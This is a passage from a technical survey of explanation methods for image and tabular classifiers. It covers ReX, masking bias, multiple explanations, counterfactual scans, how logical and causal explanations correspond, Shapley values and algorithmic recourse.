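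Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with up to eight other tools on three classifiers and four sets of pictures. Most of the other tools only rank pixels, so the researchers applied step 6 to every tool's ranking. ReX gave the smallest explanations on average in all twelve comparisons. Its explanations covered 3–4% of the picture for the convolutional networks ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but 14–22% for a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of square patches.

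A small explanation can still be in the wrong place. In a set of pictures where people had outlined the main object, 62% of ReX's average explanation for ResNet50 lay inside the outline, compared with 65% for LIME and 67% for Grad-CAM, a tool that uses the network's internal layers. ReX did better on pictures to which the researchers had added black patches, where 97% of its explanation lay outside the patches.

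### Confidence and complete explanations

A sufficient explanation can get the same top label as the full image with much lower confidence. For example, ResNet50 labels one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but gives a small sufficient explanation the same label with a confidence of only 0.04.

Kelly and Chockler therefore add a confidence threshold δ. If the original confidence is c, a δ-confident explanation must reach at least δ × c. To find a complete explanation that meets the threshold, their algorithm uses ReX's ranking to restore the highest-ranked pixels to a masked picture while masking the same pixels in the original. It stops when the first picture has the original label with enough confidence and the second no longer has that label.

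They also look for complete explanations that match the original confidence to four decimal places. The algorithm does this by adding what they call adjustment pixels. The complete explanation of the washbasin has a confidence of about 0.76, so the adjustment pixels have to bring it down to the original 0.6. The classifier also labels these pixels "washbasin" when they are shown alone, yet adding them lowers its confidence. Matching the original confidence takes 82% of this photograph.

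The experiments tested ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T on about 4,000 photographs from ImageNet and on the Pascal VOC and ECSSD collections. Computing all the explanations for one picture took about 6 seconds with ResNet50 or MobileNet and about 16 seconds with Swin-T. Kelly and Chockler also ran their algorithms on rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM. The table gives the average share of the picture needed with each ranking.

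| Source of the ranking | To keep the label | To match the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet50, about 60% on Swin-T | 59% |

How much of the image must be kept depends heavily on whether "the decision" means the label or the score. With ReX's pixel ranking, 4% of the image is enough to preserve the label, but preserving the score takes more than half. The choice of ranking matters much less for the score than for the label.

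The label a classifier assigns after a complete explanation is masked can also be informative. The ladybug is then labelled a leaf beetle, and the washbasin a toilet seat. Masking a colobus monkey's muzzle changes its label to "guenon", another kind of monkey, which suggests that ResNet50 uses the muzzle to tell the two apart. In a less clear case, MobileNet wrongly labelled one picture "ox" with a confidence of 0.29, then labelled it "moped" once the explanation was masked.

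Kelly and Chockler describe their algorithm as approximating multi-context explanations, where K contains all partial maskings of the picture. But at each step the algorithm tests the candidate pixels on only one masked background. A set of pixels can pass this test and still lose the label when a few more pixels are revealed, as happened with the ladybug. The sizes in the table are therefore better evidence about single-context sufficiency than about multi-context sufficiency.

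### The choice of mask

The main objection to masking is that the classifier may be reacting to the mask, since it learned from whole photographs and a photograph with 96% of its pixels blacked out looks like none of them. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans. It correctly labelled one scan "tumour", but when they blacked out patches that had nothing to do with the tumour, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking pushed the labels towards "healthy", even when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

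If masking pixels in black biases a classifier towards "healthy", it would distort ReX's explanations. An explanation of "tumour" would have to include extra pixels to overcome the effect of the black background. An explanation of "healthy" could be the empty set, because a fully black picture may already get that label. Changing the masking value could change both explanations.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias in a standard way, by comparing how often the classifier gives each label to masked and to unmasked pictures. If q(c) is the share of masked pictures with label c and p(c) the share of unmasked ones, the bias is the sum of q(c) ln(q(c)/p(c)) over all labels. Suppose the classifier labels half of the unmasked scans "tumour" and the rest "healthy", but labels only a tenth of the masked scans "tumour". The bias is then 0.1 ln 0.2 + 0.9 ln 1.8 ≈ 0.37. This figure doesn't separate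 the mask's side effects from its intended effect. If a mask covers a tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable label for what remains, but the change still adds to the measured bias. Masked scans that still show a tumour are therefore stronger evidence for the objection than the overall figure.

One defence of masking is that partly hidden objects are common in real photographs. Chockler and colleagues point out that a picture with a patch over it is a valid image, and they tested ReX on such pictures. But they placed the patches so that the label stayed the same, which excludes the cases that would most challenge their defence. The patches also hide much less than ReX does when it leaves 3% of a photograph visible.

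Kelly and Chockler's definitions offer a better reply. They replace the fixed masking value with a masking function, which can give each masked pixel its own value. The function could even take the values from another photograph, placing the candidate explanation on a different scene. K can then contain several backgrounds, and a multi-context explanation must produce the label on all of them. If the same pixels give "tumour" on black, on grey and on a healthy scan, the black mask is an unlikely reason for the label. Somebody still has to choose the backgrounds, and each composite picture may be unusual in its own way. The experiments don't test how well this works, because they set every masked value to 0.

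Other remedies include filling the gaps with realistic content from a second model and retraining the classifier on masked pictures. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends dropping the masked patches. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, but a vision transformer can process whichever patches remain. In Sridhar and colleagues' experiment, the transformer still processed the masked patches, because they were blacked out rather than removed. Dropping patches requires access to how the network handles its input and can hide only whole patches, so it doesn't suit a black-box tool that works with single pixels. It would still be worth trying on the transformer for which ReX's explanations were so large, since their size might reflect how that network uses a picture or might partly be an effect of the masks.

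Sridhar and colleagues' own method, MCal, corrects the classifier's output without changing the classifier itself. If z is the list of raw scores for the m possible labels, MCal replaces it with Wz + b, where W is an m × m table of numbers and b is a list of m numbers. With two labels, "tumour" and "healthy", MCal has six numbers to learn. It is trained to make the corrected label of a masked picture match the classifier's label for the unmasked one as often as possible. Because this training problem is convex, standard methods find an optimal correction of this form. They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of masked features, because the bias varies with that proportion. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP ranked the features more accurately with the corrected classifier.

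MCal may suit ReX less well. It is trained to keep the original label for every masked scan, even when the mask covers the tumour. Because its only input is the scores, it can't distinguish a hidden tumour from a side effect of masking. ReX relies on the label changing when important pixels are masked, so a correction that preserves labels too readily could make irrelevant pixels look sufficient. The explanation would also describe the corrected classifier rather than the one that made the original decision.

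A single-context explanation can still be true. ResNet50 does return "ladybug" for those pixels on a blank background. But this result may not explain the label of the original photograph, because the background there was not blank.

### Several explanations of one picture

The label a classifier gives a picture can have several sufficient explanations, just as Beth's rejection had two sufficient reasons. ResNet50 labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Chockler and colleagues used a tool called MULTEX to find two explanations that include part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. A third, with a confidence of 0.25, consists of part of the player's shorts. Somebody who saw only one of the racket explanations would conclude that the classifier was relying on the right object.

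A picture can have an enormous number of explanations. Since each explanation is minimal, none can contain another, so by Sperner's theorem a picture with n pixels has at most n-choose-⌊n/2⌋ explanations. A classifier that checks whether at least half the pixels are green reaches this limit on an entirely green picture. If the picture has four pixels, any two of them form an explanation, so there are six explanations, and a picture with twenty pixels has 184,756.

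MULTEX therefore looks for a few clearly different explanations. It takes ReX's responsibility map and places a circular "searchlight" at a random position, masking everything outside it. If the classifier still gives the original label, MULTEX reduces the circle to a small explanation using ReX's greedy step. If not, it enlarges the circle, and if that fails too, it moves the circle towards an area of higher responsibility. After several searches, it selects explanations that overlap by no more than the user allows.

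MULTEX found more than one non-overlapping explanation for 92% of 3,923 ImageNet pictures, and three was the most common number. When each explanation had to reach 90% of the original confidence, the figure fell to 48%. SAG, an earlier tool that divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid, found more than one for 30% at the same threshold. The comparison is imperfect because SAG accepts a region if the classifier's confidence in the original label is high enough, even when another label ranks higher. At a threshold close to 0, only 2% of SAG's explanations for ImageNet were for the top label.

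Deletion tests, a common way to evaluate these tools, are also harder to interpret when an image has multiple explanations. A deletion test masks pixels from the highest-ranked down and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls, on the assumption that a good ranking makes it fall fast. ReX's map of one starfish image has four peaks, and each yields its own explanation. Masking the pixels around one peak leaves the other three, so the confidence falls slowly even though the ranking is informative. Chockler and colleagues argue that the test measures how many explanations an image has more than how good the ranking is.

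### Changing a scan instead of masking it

Masking does little to explain why a classifier found no tumour. Blacking out part of a healthy scan shouldn't make a tumour appear, so there may be no necessary explanation, and the sufficient one may be empty. A doctor can ask what would have to be different for the classifier to report a tumour, but answering that requires an intervention that gives pixels new values.

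Most tools that produce such counterfactual images use a generative model, a second network trained to make realistic pictures. One then can't be sure whether a change in the image reflects the classifier or the generator. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid a second network by reusing explanations from ReX:

1. They compute explanations in advance for a collection of scans that the classifier labels "diseased".
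2. Given a scan labelled "healthy", they find the most similar diseased one and list the pixel values in its explanation.
3. They choose a small rectangle in the healthy scan, at the place where the explanation lies in the other scan. A doctor could choose a different place.
4. They move the values inside the rectangle step by step towards values on the list, running the classifier after each step.
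5. If the scan has changed too much and the label is still "healthy", they try a larger rectangle. Once the label changes, they smooth the edges.

The result is an approximately minimal change that reverses the label. The change need not look like a disease. If a slight, medically meaningless change switches the label to "tumour", the method has exposed a weakness in the classifier, as Kelly and colleagues intend.

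They tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative, some of them wrongly. An image counted as a success only if it changed the label and stayed within a set distance of the original. One of their distance measures, LPIPS, is designed to match human judgements of similarity. The version that uses complete explanations succeeded for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin pictures within 0.48. At short distances it did better than two generative models, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model. At longer distances on the skin pictures, both models did better, as did pasting a complete explanation from the nearest diseased picture into the healthy one.

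This way of scoring favours a method that makes small local changes, since generative models are designed to produce realistic images and often alter the whole picture. But there is other evidence against the GAN, because its images were much more alike than the original scans were. This suggests that it had learned one way of changing the label and applied it to every scan.

The method can insert only values that occur in its stored explanations, so it needs a varied collection of diseased scans. Some of the uncertainty about masking also applies here, because ReX found those explanations using masked pictures. However, the final test runs the classifier on a nearly intact scan, so a black background can't have changed the label. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether the images help clinicians find a classifier's mistakes.

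## Whether logical and causal explanations agree

Alice's sex and lack of property together are an abductive explanation of her rejection in logical terms and a sufficient cause of it in causal terms. The two definitions come from different fields, but for many classifiers they select the same sets of features. For those classifiers, researchers still disagree about which alternative inputs to consider and how thoroughly to check them.

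### Three matching pairs of definitions

| Logical term | Causal term | In the bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| contrastive explanation | actual cause | Alice: not male; not an owner |
| abductive explanation | sufficient cause | Alice: not male and not an owner |
| prime implicant | explanation relative to all contexts | rejection: no job; not male and not an owner |

The matches hold for every classifier that meets four assumptions:

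- No feature affects another, and the decision depends on nothing but the features.
- Every combination of feature values is a possible instance and occurs in some context.
- The classifier gives at least two different decisions.
- Every feature is a yes-or-no question.

The following argument derives from the definitions of Liu and Lorini and of Chockler and Halpern, but neither pair states its conclusion as a theorem.

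AC2 requires that changing the values of some features would change the decision. When features are independent, as in the bank's model, holding the others at their actual values makes no difference. AC2 therefore requires an instance that differs from the applicant only in those features and gets a different decision. A contrastive explanation has the same requirement. Both definitions also require that no smaller set of features meets this condition.

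Condition SC3 in the definition of a sufficient cause requires that setting certain features produces the decision in every context. The remaining features take every combination of values as the context varies, so SC3 gives the same guarantee as an abductive explanation. Chockler and Halpern's theorem about when sufficiency is enough shows that SC2 adds no restriction, and the definitions of sufficient cause and abductive explanation both keep only the smallest sets of features. A prime implicant also gives this guarantee, but it need not be true of a particular applicant. Like an explanation relative to all contexts, it describes the whole classifier.

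The matches can fail without these assumptions. If the bank lends only to people without property, Liu and Lorini's model contains no owners, so Alice's lack of property isn't a contrastive explanation. But we can set owner to 1 in the causal model, and the rule then accepts her, so her lack of property is still an actual cause. A bank that rejects everybody violates the third assumption. The abductive explanation of its decisions is the empty set, since no feature needs to be held fixed, but the decisions have no sufficient cause, because no change to an applicant's features would alter them.

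When features can take more than two values, whether contrastive explanations match actual causes depends on how AC3 is worded. They match under Halpern's wording but not under Kelly and Chockler's. In the three-way election described earlier, for example, the nine votes are an actual cause under Kelly and Chockler's wording but not a contrastive explanation, because eight of those voters could have changed the result without the ninth.

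### Hitting sets in causal terms

Under the four assumptions, the hitting-set theorem described earlier also holds for causes. Each sufficient cause is a minimal set that contains a feature from every actual cause, and vice versa. Alice's sufficient cause, for example, must contain both her sex and her lack of property. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) illustrates the theorem with a classifier whose explanations have the same pattern as Beth's. Its abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {3}, and its contrastive explanations are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. For Beth, 1 is her sex, 2 is her lack of property and 3 is her unemployment.

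*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also states that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation of a decision exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. An abductive explanation is a smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations, so if we drop a feature from it, it must miss some contrastive explanation, which therefore contains that feature. Under the four assumptions, this means that every value in a sufficient cause is part of an actual cause, whereas SC2 in Halpern's definition requires this of only one value.

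*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) notes that if a classifier is small enough to write out as a table, algorithms can find all the explanations of a decision in time polynomial in the table's size. However, the table doubles in size with each added yes-or-no feature.

The hitting-set relationship can fail when causes form a chain. In the stone-throwing model, Suzy's throw and her rock's hit are each an actual cause of the bottle shattering. A set that intersects both causes must therefore contain both events. But her throw alone is a sufficient cause, because making her throw breaks the bottle in every context.

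### How far the published equivalences reach

Kelly and Chockler prove that a multi-context sufficient explanation is the same as an abductive explanation if the set K contains all possible contexts. The scope of this result depends on the causal model. In their general method for modeling classification problems, the contexts cover every possible input. In their image model, each pixel is either visible or masked, so with a single masking value, the contexts cover only the maskings of one photograph.

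For example, suppose a picture is a single white pixel, and a classifier labels the picture "A" if the pixel is white or black and "B" if it is grey. If the only mask is black, masking the pixel doesn't change the label, so the multi-context explanation is the empty set. When all three shades are allowed, the abductive explanation is the pixel itself, because turning it grey changes the label. For the two explanations to agree, K must also include a masking function that turns the pixel grey.

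A single-context explanation, the kind that ReX approximates, guarantees less because it covers only one setting of the other pixels. One setting would be enough if the classifier were monotonic, but the ladybug photograph showed that ResNet50 isn't.

Another of Kelly and Chockler's lemmas equates contrastive explanations with both actual causes and single-context sufficient explanations. The lemma is right about actual causes when the variables are yes-or-no, but wrong about sufficient explanations if all three terms concern the original photograph. In the three-part ladybug picture, a and c are both contrastive explanations, but only a is a single-context sufficient explanation. Contrastive explanations instead correspond to *necessary* explanations, and one of Kelly and Chockler's captions uses the phrase "Contrastive (necessary) explanation".

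One can make the lemma hold by starting from the fully masked picture. A single-context sufficient explanation of "ladybug" is then both a contrastive explanation and an actual cause of the blank picture *not* getting that label. This reading is consistent, but it explains the classification of a blank picture, and the person asking usually wants to know about the photograph.

### Diagnosing a decision as a fault

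Hitting sets came into explainable AI from the study of faulty systems, and Leopoldo Bertossi returns to that subject in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*. In his example, a circuit's AND gate receives a 1 and a 0, and an OR gate combines the result with another input, which is 1. The circuit should output 1 but outputs 0, which contradicts the assumption that both gates work. A diagnosis is a set of components that removes the contradiction if we assume they are faulty and the rest work. The only minimal diagnosis is the OR gate, since a fault in the AND gate alone could not produce the 0.

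Bertossi then treats the consistency check as a classifier. Its inputs specify which gates are faulty, and it outputs "yes" if this is consistent with the observation and "no" otherwise. The assumption that the OR gate works is an actual cause of the output "no". More generally, he states that a component belongs to a minimal diagnosis exactly when the assumption that it works is an actual cause of "no", with the rest of the diagnosis as the other changes needed to make the output "yes".

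The translation also works in reverse. To explain Alice's rejection, we pretend that acceptance was the correct output and ask which entries on her form could be wrong. The two minimal diagnoses, a wrong entry for sex and a wrong entry for ownership, are her contrastive explanations.

The theory of diagnosis also uses conflicts, which are sets of components that can't all be working. If acceptance was the correct decision, Alice's entries for sex and ownership can't both be right. No smaller set of entries conflicts with acceptance, so her only minimal conflict is also her abductive explanation. Bertossi leaves closer connections with abductive explanations to future work, but for classifiers with two decisions this connection follows from the definitions, because a set of entries conflicts with the opposite decision exactly when it guarantees the actual one.

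Logical explanations match actual causes less reliably for classifiers than for circuits. In Bertossi's circuit models, adding components to a diagnosis always yields another diagnosis. Classifiers often lack this property. For example, changing only Alice's sex gets her the loan, but changing both her sex and her employment does not.

The difference matters because Bertossi counts a value as an actual cause if changing it alters the output after some other changes that don't alter the output by themselves. Suppose all three parts of the ladybug picture are masked. Revealing a and b gives "eft", and revealing c as well gives "ladybug", so the masking of c is an actual cause of the blank picture's not being labelled "ladybug". But revealing a alone also gives "ladybug", and c belongs to no smallest set of changes that produces that label. The masking of c is therefore not part of a cause under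 Halpern's 2015 definition.

### Counterfactuals that cover more than one case

A contrastive explanation guarantees a different decision for only one changed application. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, extend the guarantee to other applications by stating which features must stay the same. For Alice, their method could work as follows:

1. Find a contrastive explanation, such as her lack of property, and the changed application that reverses the decision. Here it is an employed woman in the centre who owns property.
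2. Find an abductive explanation of the *new* decision that includes the changed feature. Here it is employed ∧ owner.
3. Report the changed feature as what must change and the rest of the abductive explanation as what must stay.

The resulting advice to Alice is, "If you owned a property and kept your job, the bank would accept you, whatever your sex and address." Her job is not a cause of her rejection, so it appears in neither her contrastive nor her abductive explanations, but she needs to know that the advice depends on keeping it. In causal terms, her lack of property is an actual cause of the rejection, and the property and the job together would be a sufficient cause of acceptance.

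Ignatiev and colleagues prove that step 2 always succeeds, and that the features to change are exactly those in the contrastive explanations. The wider guarantee therefore never requires more changes. It is also much faster to compute than an explanation based on Liu and Lorini's conditional, which requires listing all the closest instances with a different decision. On 3,755 predictions by ensembles of decision trees, the new method took 2.1 seconds on average and always finished. Listing the closest instances exceeded a five-minute limit in 428 cases.

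### Guarantees and scale

Ignatiev and colleagues find such explanations by repeatedly using a solver to check whether any instance with certain feature values gets a different decision. For a neural network, they translate each unit into linear constraints and a binary variable for whether the unit is active. If the solver finds no instance with those values that gets a different decision, none exists, even among instances nobody has tried.

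The 2026 experiments computed abductive and contrastive explanations for neural networks that were not restricted to being monotonic or linear, at an average of 0.3 seconds per prediction. Kelly and Chockler's claim that these explanations require a monotonic or linear model to be "effectively computable" is therefore too strong. But the networks in the experiments had at most 60 inputs and 1,121 learned parameters, while Kelly and Chockler's algorithms process a photograph of about 50,000 pixels in seconds on ResNet50, a far larger network.

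This speed comes from approximation rather than from the causal definitions. Kelly and Chockler prove that exact explanations are equally hard to verify in both frameworks. A masking tool runs the classifier on a limited number of pictures. One run can show that a set of pixels is not sufficient, but no practical number of runs can show that it is sufficient for every background.

Sampling is a compromise. If the label stays the same on 1,000 backgrounds drawn at random from a distribution, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the backgrounds in that distribution would change it. This probabilistic guarantee resembles Chockler and Halpern's partial explanations, in which β is the probability that the label stays the same.

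A full guarantee also tends to make explanations longer. The abductive explanations for the neural networks contained 20 features on average, from datasets that averaged 27. In the counterfactual explanations, only 17% of the features were free to vary. For 22% of the predictions, no features were free, so the guarantee covered a single instance. Choosing the changed instance more carefully raised the share of free features to 22% and cut the share of predictions with none to 12%. The tree ensembles left 58% of the features free. The neural network results give some support to Chockler and colleagues' view that guaranteed explanations of images would be unhelpful, although the datasets were tabular.

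### A test where the right answer is known

For most classifiers, nobody knows the correct explanation of a decision, so researchers can't measure how close an approximate explanation comes to it. Boolean formulas such as the bank's rule are an exception. Tritscher and colleagues (2020) trained networks to compute a few handmade formulas and checked whether explanation tools ranked the relevant inputs highest. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) extends this test to random formulas and uses a finer measure of importance, the degree of responsibility.

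An input's responsibility here is 1 divided by the size of the smallest contrastive explanation that contains it, because actual causes match contrastive explanations. Alice's sex and lack of property each have a responsibility of 1, and her job and address each have 0. Beth's sex, unemployment and lack of property each have a responsibility of ½.

When each variable occurs only once in a formula, as in the bank's rule, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues can calculate responsibility in two quick passes. The first pass works upwards and counts the fewest inputs that must change to reverse each part of the formula. For Beth, reversing "male or owner" takes one change and reversing the whole rule takes two. The second pass works downwards and counts how many other inputs must change before changing a given input reverses the result. Beth's employment needs one other change, so its responsibility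 is ½. For other formulas, the researchers checked every row of the truth table.

The researchers generated ten formulas of each size from three to ten variables, in two families. One family uses only "and" and "or", and the other also uses "not" and "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. Each network had twelve inputs, some of them irrelevant, and learned its formula perfectly. They tested the tools on all 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of input values.

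They also introduced B-ReX, a version of ReX for Boolean inputs. They compared each tool's scores with the correct responsibilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are and is 0 for a perfect match. For example, a tool that divided the importance equally among Alice's sex, ownership and job would score 0.13, using natural logarithms. The table gives the average divergence for formulas with ten variables.

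| Tool | Uses the network's internals | "And", "or" only | Also "not", "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | no | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | yes | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | yes | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | no | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | no | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input × Gradient | yes | 0.487 | 0.342 |

B-ReX also had the lowest divergence at every smaller size in both families. But the benchmark favours B-ReX, because B-ReX is designed to estimate responsibility. Shapley values measure a feature's average contribution to the output over the possible orders of revealing the features. If all sixteen instances of the bank's form are equally likely, Alice's job has a Shapley value of +5/24 towards acceptance, while her sex and lack of property have −7/24 each. Her job did help her application, so the positive value is correct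 for what it measures, even though her job's responsibility for the rejection is 0.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also repeated the older test, which doesn't use responsibility. B-ReX ranked the relevant inputs highest in at least 98% of cases for three simple formulas. For a harder formula, (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ⊕ x₄), where ⊕ is "exclusive or", B-ReX did so in 64% of cases, compared with 77% for Saliency and 73% for DeepLift.

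The benchmark is also weak evidence about masked photographs. B-ReX masks a variable by leaving it unassigned, and the formulas use a three-valued logic that gives a definite result only if the assigned variables determine it. A definite result therefore holds whatever values the unassigned variables take. When pixels are blacked out, the network processes black like any other colour, so its output may not hold for other values of those pixels.

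### Evidence that would settle more of the dispute

The Boolean benchmark compares rankings of features, but the dispute about guarantees concerns the sets of features that tools present as explanations. The same networks could be used to test those sets. With only 4,096 possible inputs, a researcher could list every exact abductive explanation and compare them with the set that a masking tool returns. The comparison would show how often the tool's set guarantees the decision and, when it doesn't, how many features it lacks and what share of the possible completions changes the decision. Solvers could extend the comparison to networks that classify very small pictures. If masking explanations usually came close to a guarantee on these small networks, and continued to do so as the networks grew, that would be a reason to trust them on networks too large for a solver.

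Comparing logical and causal explanations requires a choice of alternative inputs, which depends on what the person asking wants to know. A radiologist may care only about realistic scans, while someone testing a network's security may care about every possible pattern of pixels. An experiment could show whether a guarantee that explanations hold on many backgrounds matters to users in practice. One group would see explanations with this guarantee, and another would see single-context explanations. Both would then predict the classifier's label as more of each picture became visible. If the single-context group expected "ladybug" where the network returns "eft", and the other group avoided such mistakes, the guarantee would be worth the extra time and longer explanations it requires.

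## Explaining the model or the world when features depend on each other

Logical and causal explanations match only if no feature affects another. Suppose, for example, that a bank accepts applicants who have a job and own property, and rejects everyone else. In its town, people buy property when they find work and lose it when they lose their job, so owner = employed. Dana has no job or property, so the bank rejects her.

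If we treat the two features as independent, changing either one alone leaves Dana rejected, while changing both gets her the loan, so the only actual cause is the pair of values, no job and no property. If we add the equation owner = employed, giving Dana a job also gives her a property, so her unemployment is an actual cause by itself. Giving her a property doesn't give her a job, so she is still rejected. The pair is no longer a cause because it isn't minimal, which leaves unemployment as the only cause.

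The bank's rule is the same in both models, but the equation alters what a change to "employed" represents. Without the equation, the change represents an edit to one entry on a form, whereas with it, the change represents Dana finding work, which changes other things in her life.

### Changing a program's inputs separately

Janzing and colleagues defend changing features separately because we can set a program's inputs one at a time. They use this point to settle a dispute about Shapley values, which divide among the features the difference between a classifier's output for one case and its average output. Each feature's share is its average contribution over the possible orders in which the features can be revealed.

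In symbols, let v(T) be the expected output when we know only the features in the set T. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ (v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)) / (n × C(n−1, |T|))

The sum covers every set T that leaves out i, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of such sets of the same size as T.

To calculate v(T), we need values for the features outside T. Conditioning draws them only from cases that match the known values of the features in T. Intervention draws them from all cases, as though someone had set the features in T without regard to the rest.

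Janzing and colleagues compare the two methods on the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. The output for the input (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is ½, so each method divides a difference of ½ between the two features.

| Features known | Expected output by conditioning | Expected output by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
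| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 |

If we compute Shapley values by conditioning, x₂ adds ½ when we reveal it first and nothing when we reveal it second, so its value is the average, ¼. If we compute them by intervening, x₂ adds nothing in either order, so its value is 0 and x₁ gets the whole ½.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that intervention is the right method, because a feature that doesn't affect the output of f should get no credit. Shapley values guarantee this only for a feature that doesn't affect the value function v. Conditioning makes v reflect the dependence between the features, so v depends on x₂ even though f doesn't.

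Janzing and colleagues mainly criticize the theory behind SHAP. Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, defined its scores by conditioning, but their software used the interventional average as an approximation, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation was itself correct, and that researchers who tried to improve it by estimating the conditional average made it worse.

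Their experiments add little to this argument. They used linear functions and took a feature's correct credit to be its coefficient multiplied by its distance from its average. Interventional values came closer to this standard than conditional ones. But revealing a feature of a linear function changes the interventional average by exactly this amount, whatever order the features are revealed in, so in choosing this standard they had already assumed that the interventional answer is right.

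Intervention also requires running f on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data, just as masking most of a photograph produces an image unlike any the classifier learned from. Suppose a second program returns x₂ instead of x₁. The two programs agree on every case that can occur, and conditioning gives both the same credits, ¼ for each feature. Intervention gives all the credit to x₁ in the first program and to x₂ in the second. An engineer needs to know which feature each program uses, because a fault in recording x₁ would affect only the first. This makes no difference to an applicant whose two features always change together.

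Conditioning doesn't measure the effect of changing a feature in the world, either. If x₁ causes x₂, changing x₂ doesn't change x₁ or the output, so x₂ should get a credit of 0. If x₂ causes x₁, changing x₂ also changes the output, and the same averaging gives x₂ a credit of ¼. Conditioning gives ¼ in both cases because the correlation is the same whichever feature causes the other. Heskes and colleagues (2020) proposed a version of Shapley values that uses a given causal graph, but the dispute continues. *cc-Shapley* (2026) is subtitled "Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context".

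### Advice on how to reverse a decision

Recourse is the process of getting an unfavourable decision reversed. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how advice on recourse can go wrong if it treats features as independent. In their example, a bank adds an applicant's salary to five times her savings and grants the loan if the total reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 has a total of 200,000. If only one feature changes, she needs a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000.

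But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so savings = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects savings. Karimi and colleagues work out the effect of a raise in three steps:

1. Infer the background conditions from what we know about her. Here U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Intervene by setting her salary to 85,000.
3. Recompute the rest. Her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and her total becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

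A raise of 10,000 is therefore enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 to the total, one directly and 1.5 through her savings.

Ignoring dependence can also produce advice that fails. In another of their examples, a farming team wants a better rice harvest, and a counterfactual explanation recommends moving the paddy to higher ground. But the temperature drops by about 1 °C for every 100 metres of height, so the predicted harvest may not improve.

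Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the listed features is guaranteed to work only if those features affect no others. Advice without this guarantee can still succeed. For example, if the applicant's salary rose to 100,000, her savings would rise to 32,500 and her total to 262,500. This total is well above the threshold, so the recommended raise was larger than she needed.

Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the set of interventions that takes the least effort and reverses the decision once all its effects have followed. They also prove that the result never takes more effort than successful advice from a counterfactual explanation. This is almost true by construction, because their search includes such advice among its options. On German credit data, advice from counterfactual explanations took 39% more effort on average for one type of classifier and 65% more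 for another. However, they estimated the equations by linear regression and calculated effort within the resulting model, and nobody followed the advice, so the figures don't show whether it would have worked.

Acting on the world also differs from overwriting an equation. If the applicant borrows money from her family, she adds to her savings but can still put aside 30% of her salary. Karimi and colleagues represent this as an additive intervention, which keeps the equation and adds an amount to its result. Some features can be changed only indirectly. A person can't set her credit score, for example, but can raise it by earning or saving more. A single action may also change several features, as when a new job affects both income and length of employment. Taking the job isn't an intervention on income in Woodward's sense if the bank also considers length of employment.

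### Explanations that say what to leave alone

An applicant who hears that a salary of 85,000 would be enough might decide that she can now spend her savings. Beckers wants explanations to rule out this mistake. In his version of the example, savings equal 30% of salary plus an initial deposit. He distinguishes three ways in which setting the variables X to the values x can be sufficient for an outcome:

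- X = x is *weakly sufficient* if it produces the outcome in every context, provided that nobody intervenes on anything else.
- X = x is *directly sufficient* if it produces the outcome whatever values somebody gives to all the other variables.
- X = x is *strongly sufficient along N*, where N is a set of variables that includes the outcome, if it determines the values of everything in N whatever values somebody gives to the variables outside X and N.

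Weak sufficiency is equivalent to condition SC3 in Halpern's definition of a sufficient cause, and direct sufficiency is what an abductive explanation guarantees. A salary of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are weakly sufficient for the loan, because they lead to savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000. They aren't directly sufficient, because if the applicant spends 20,000, her total falls to 150,000 and the bank rejects her. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient, since five times that amount exceeds the threshold whatever her salary.

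For Beckers, a sufficient explanation consists of both X = x and N. The bank could tell the applicant that her salary and deposit are enough as long as nobody interferes with her savings. Her savings could then still rise with her salary, whereas holding them fixed would be an intervention that prevents this. An explanation is *good* if neither X nor N contains anything unnecessary.

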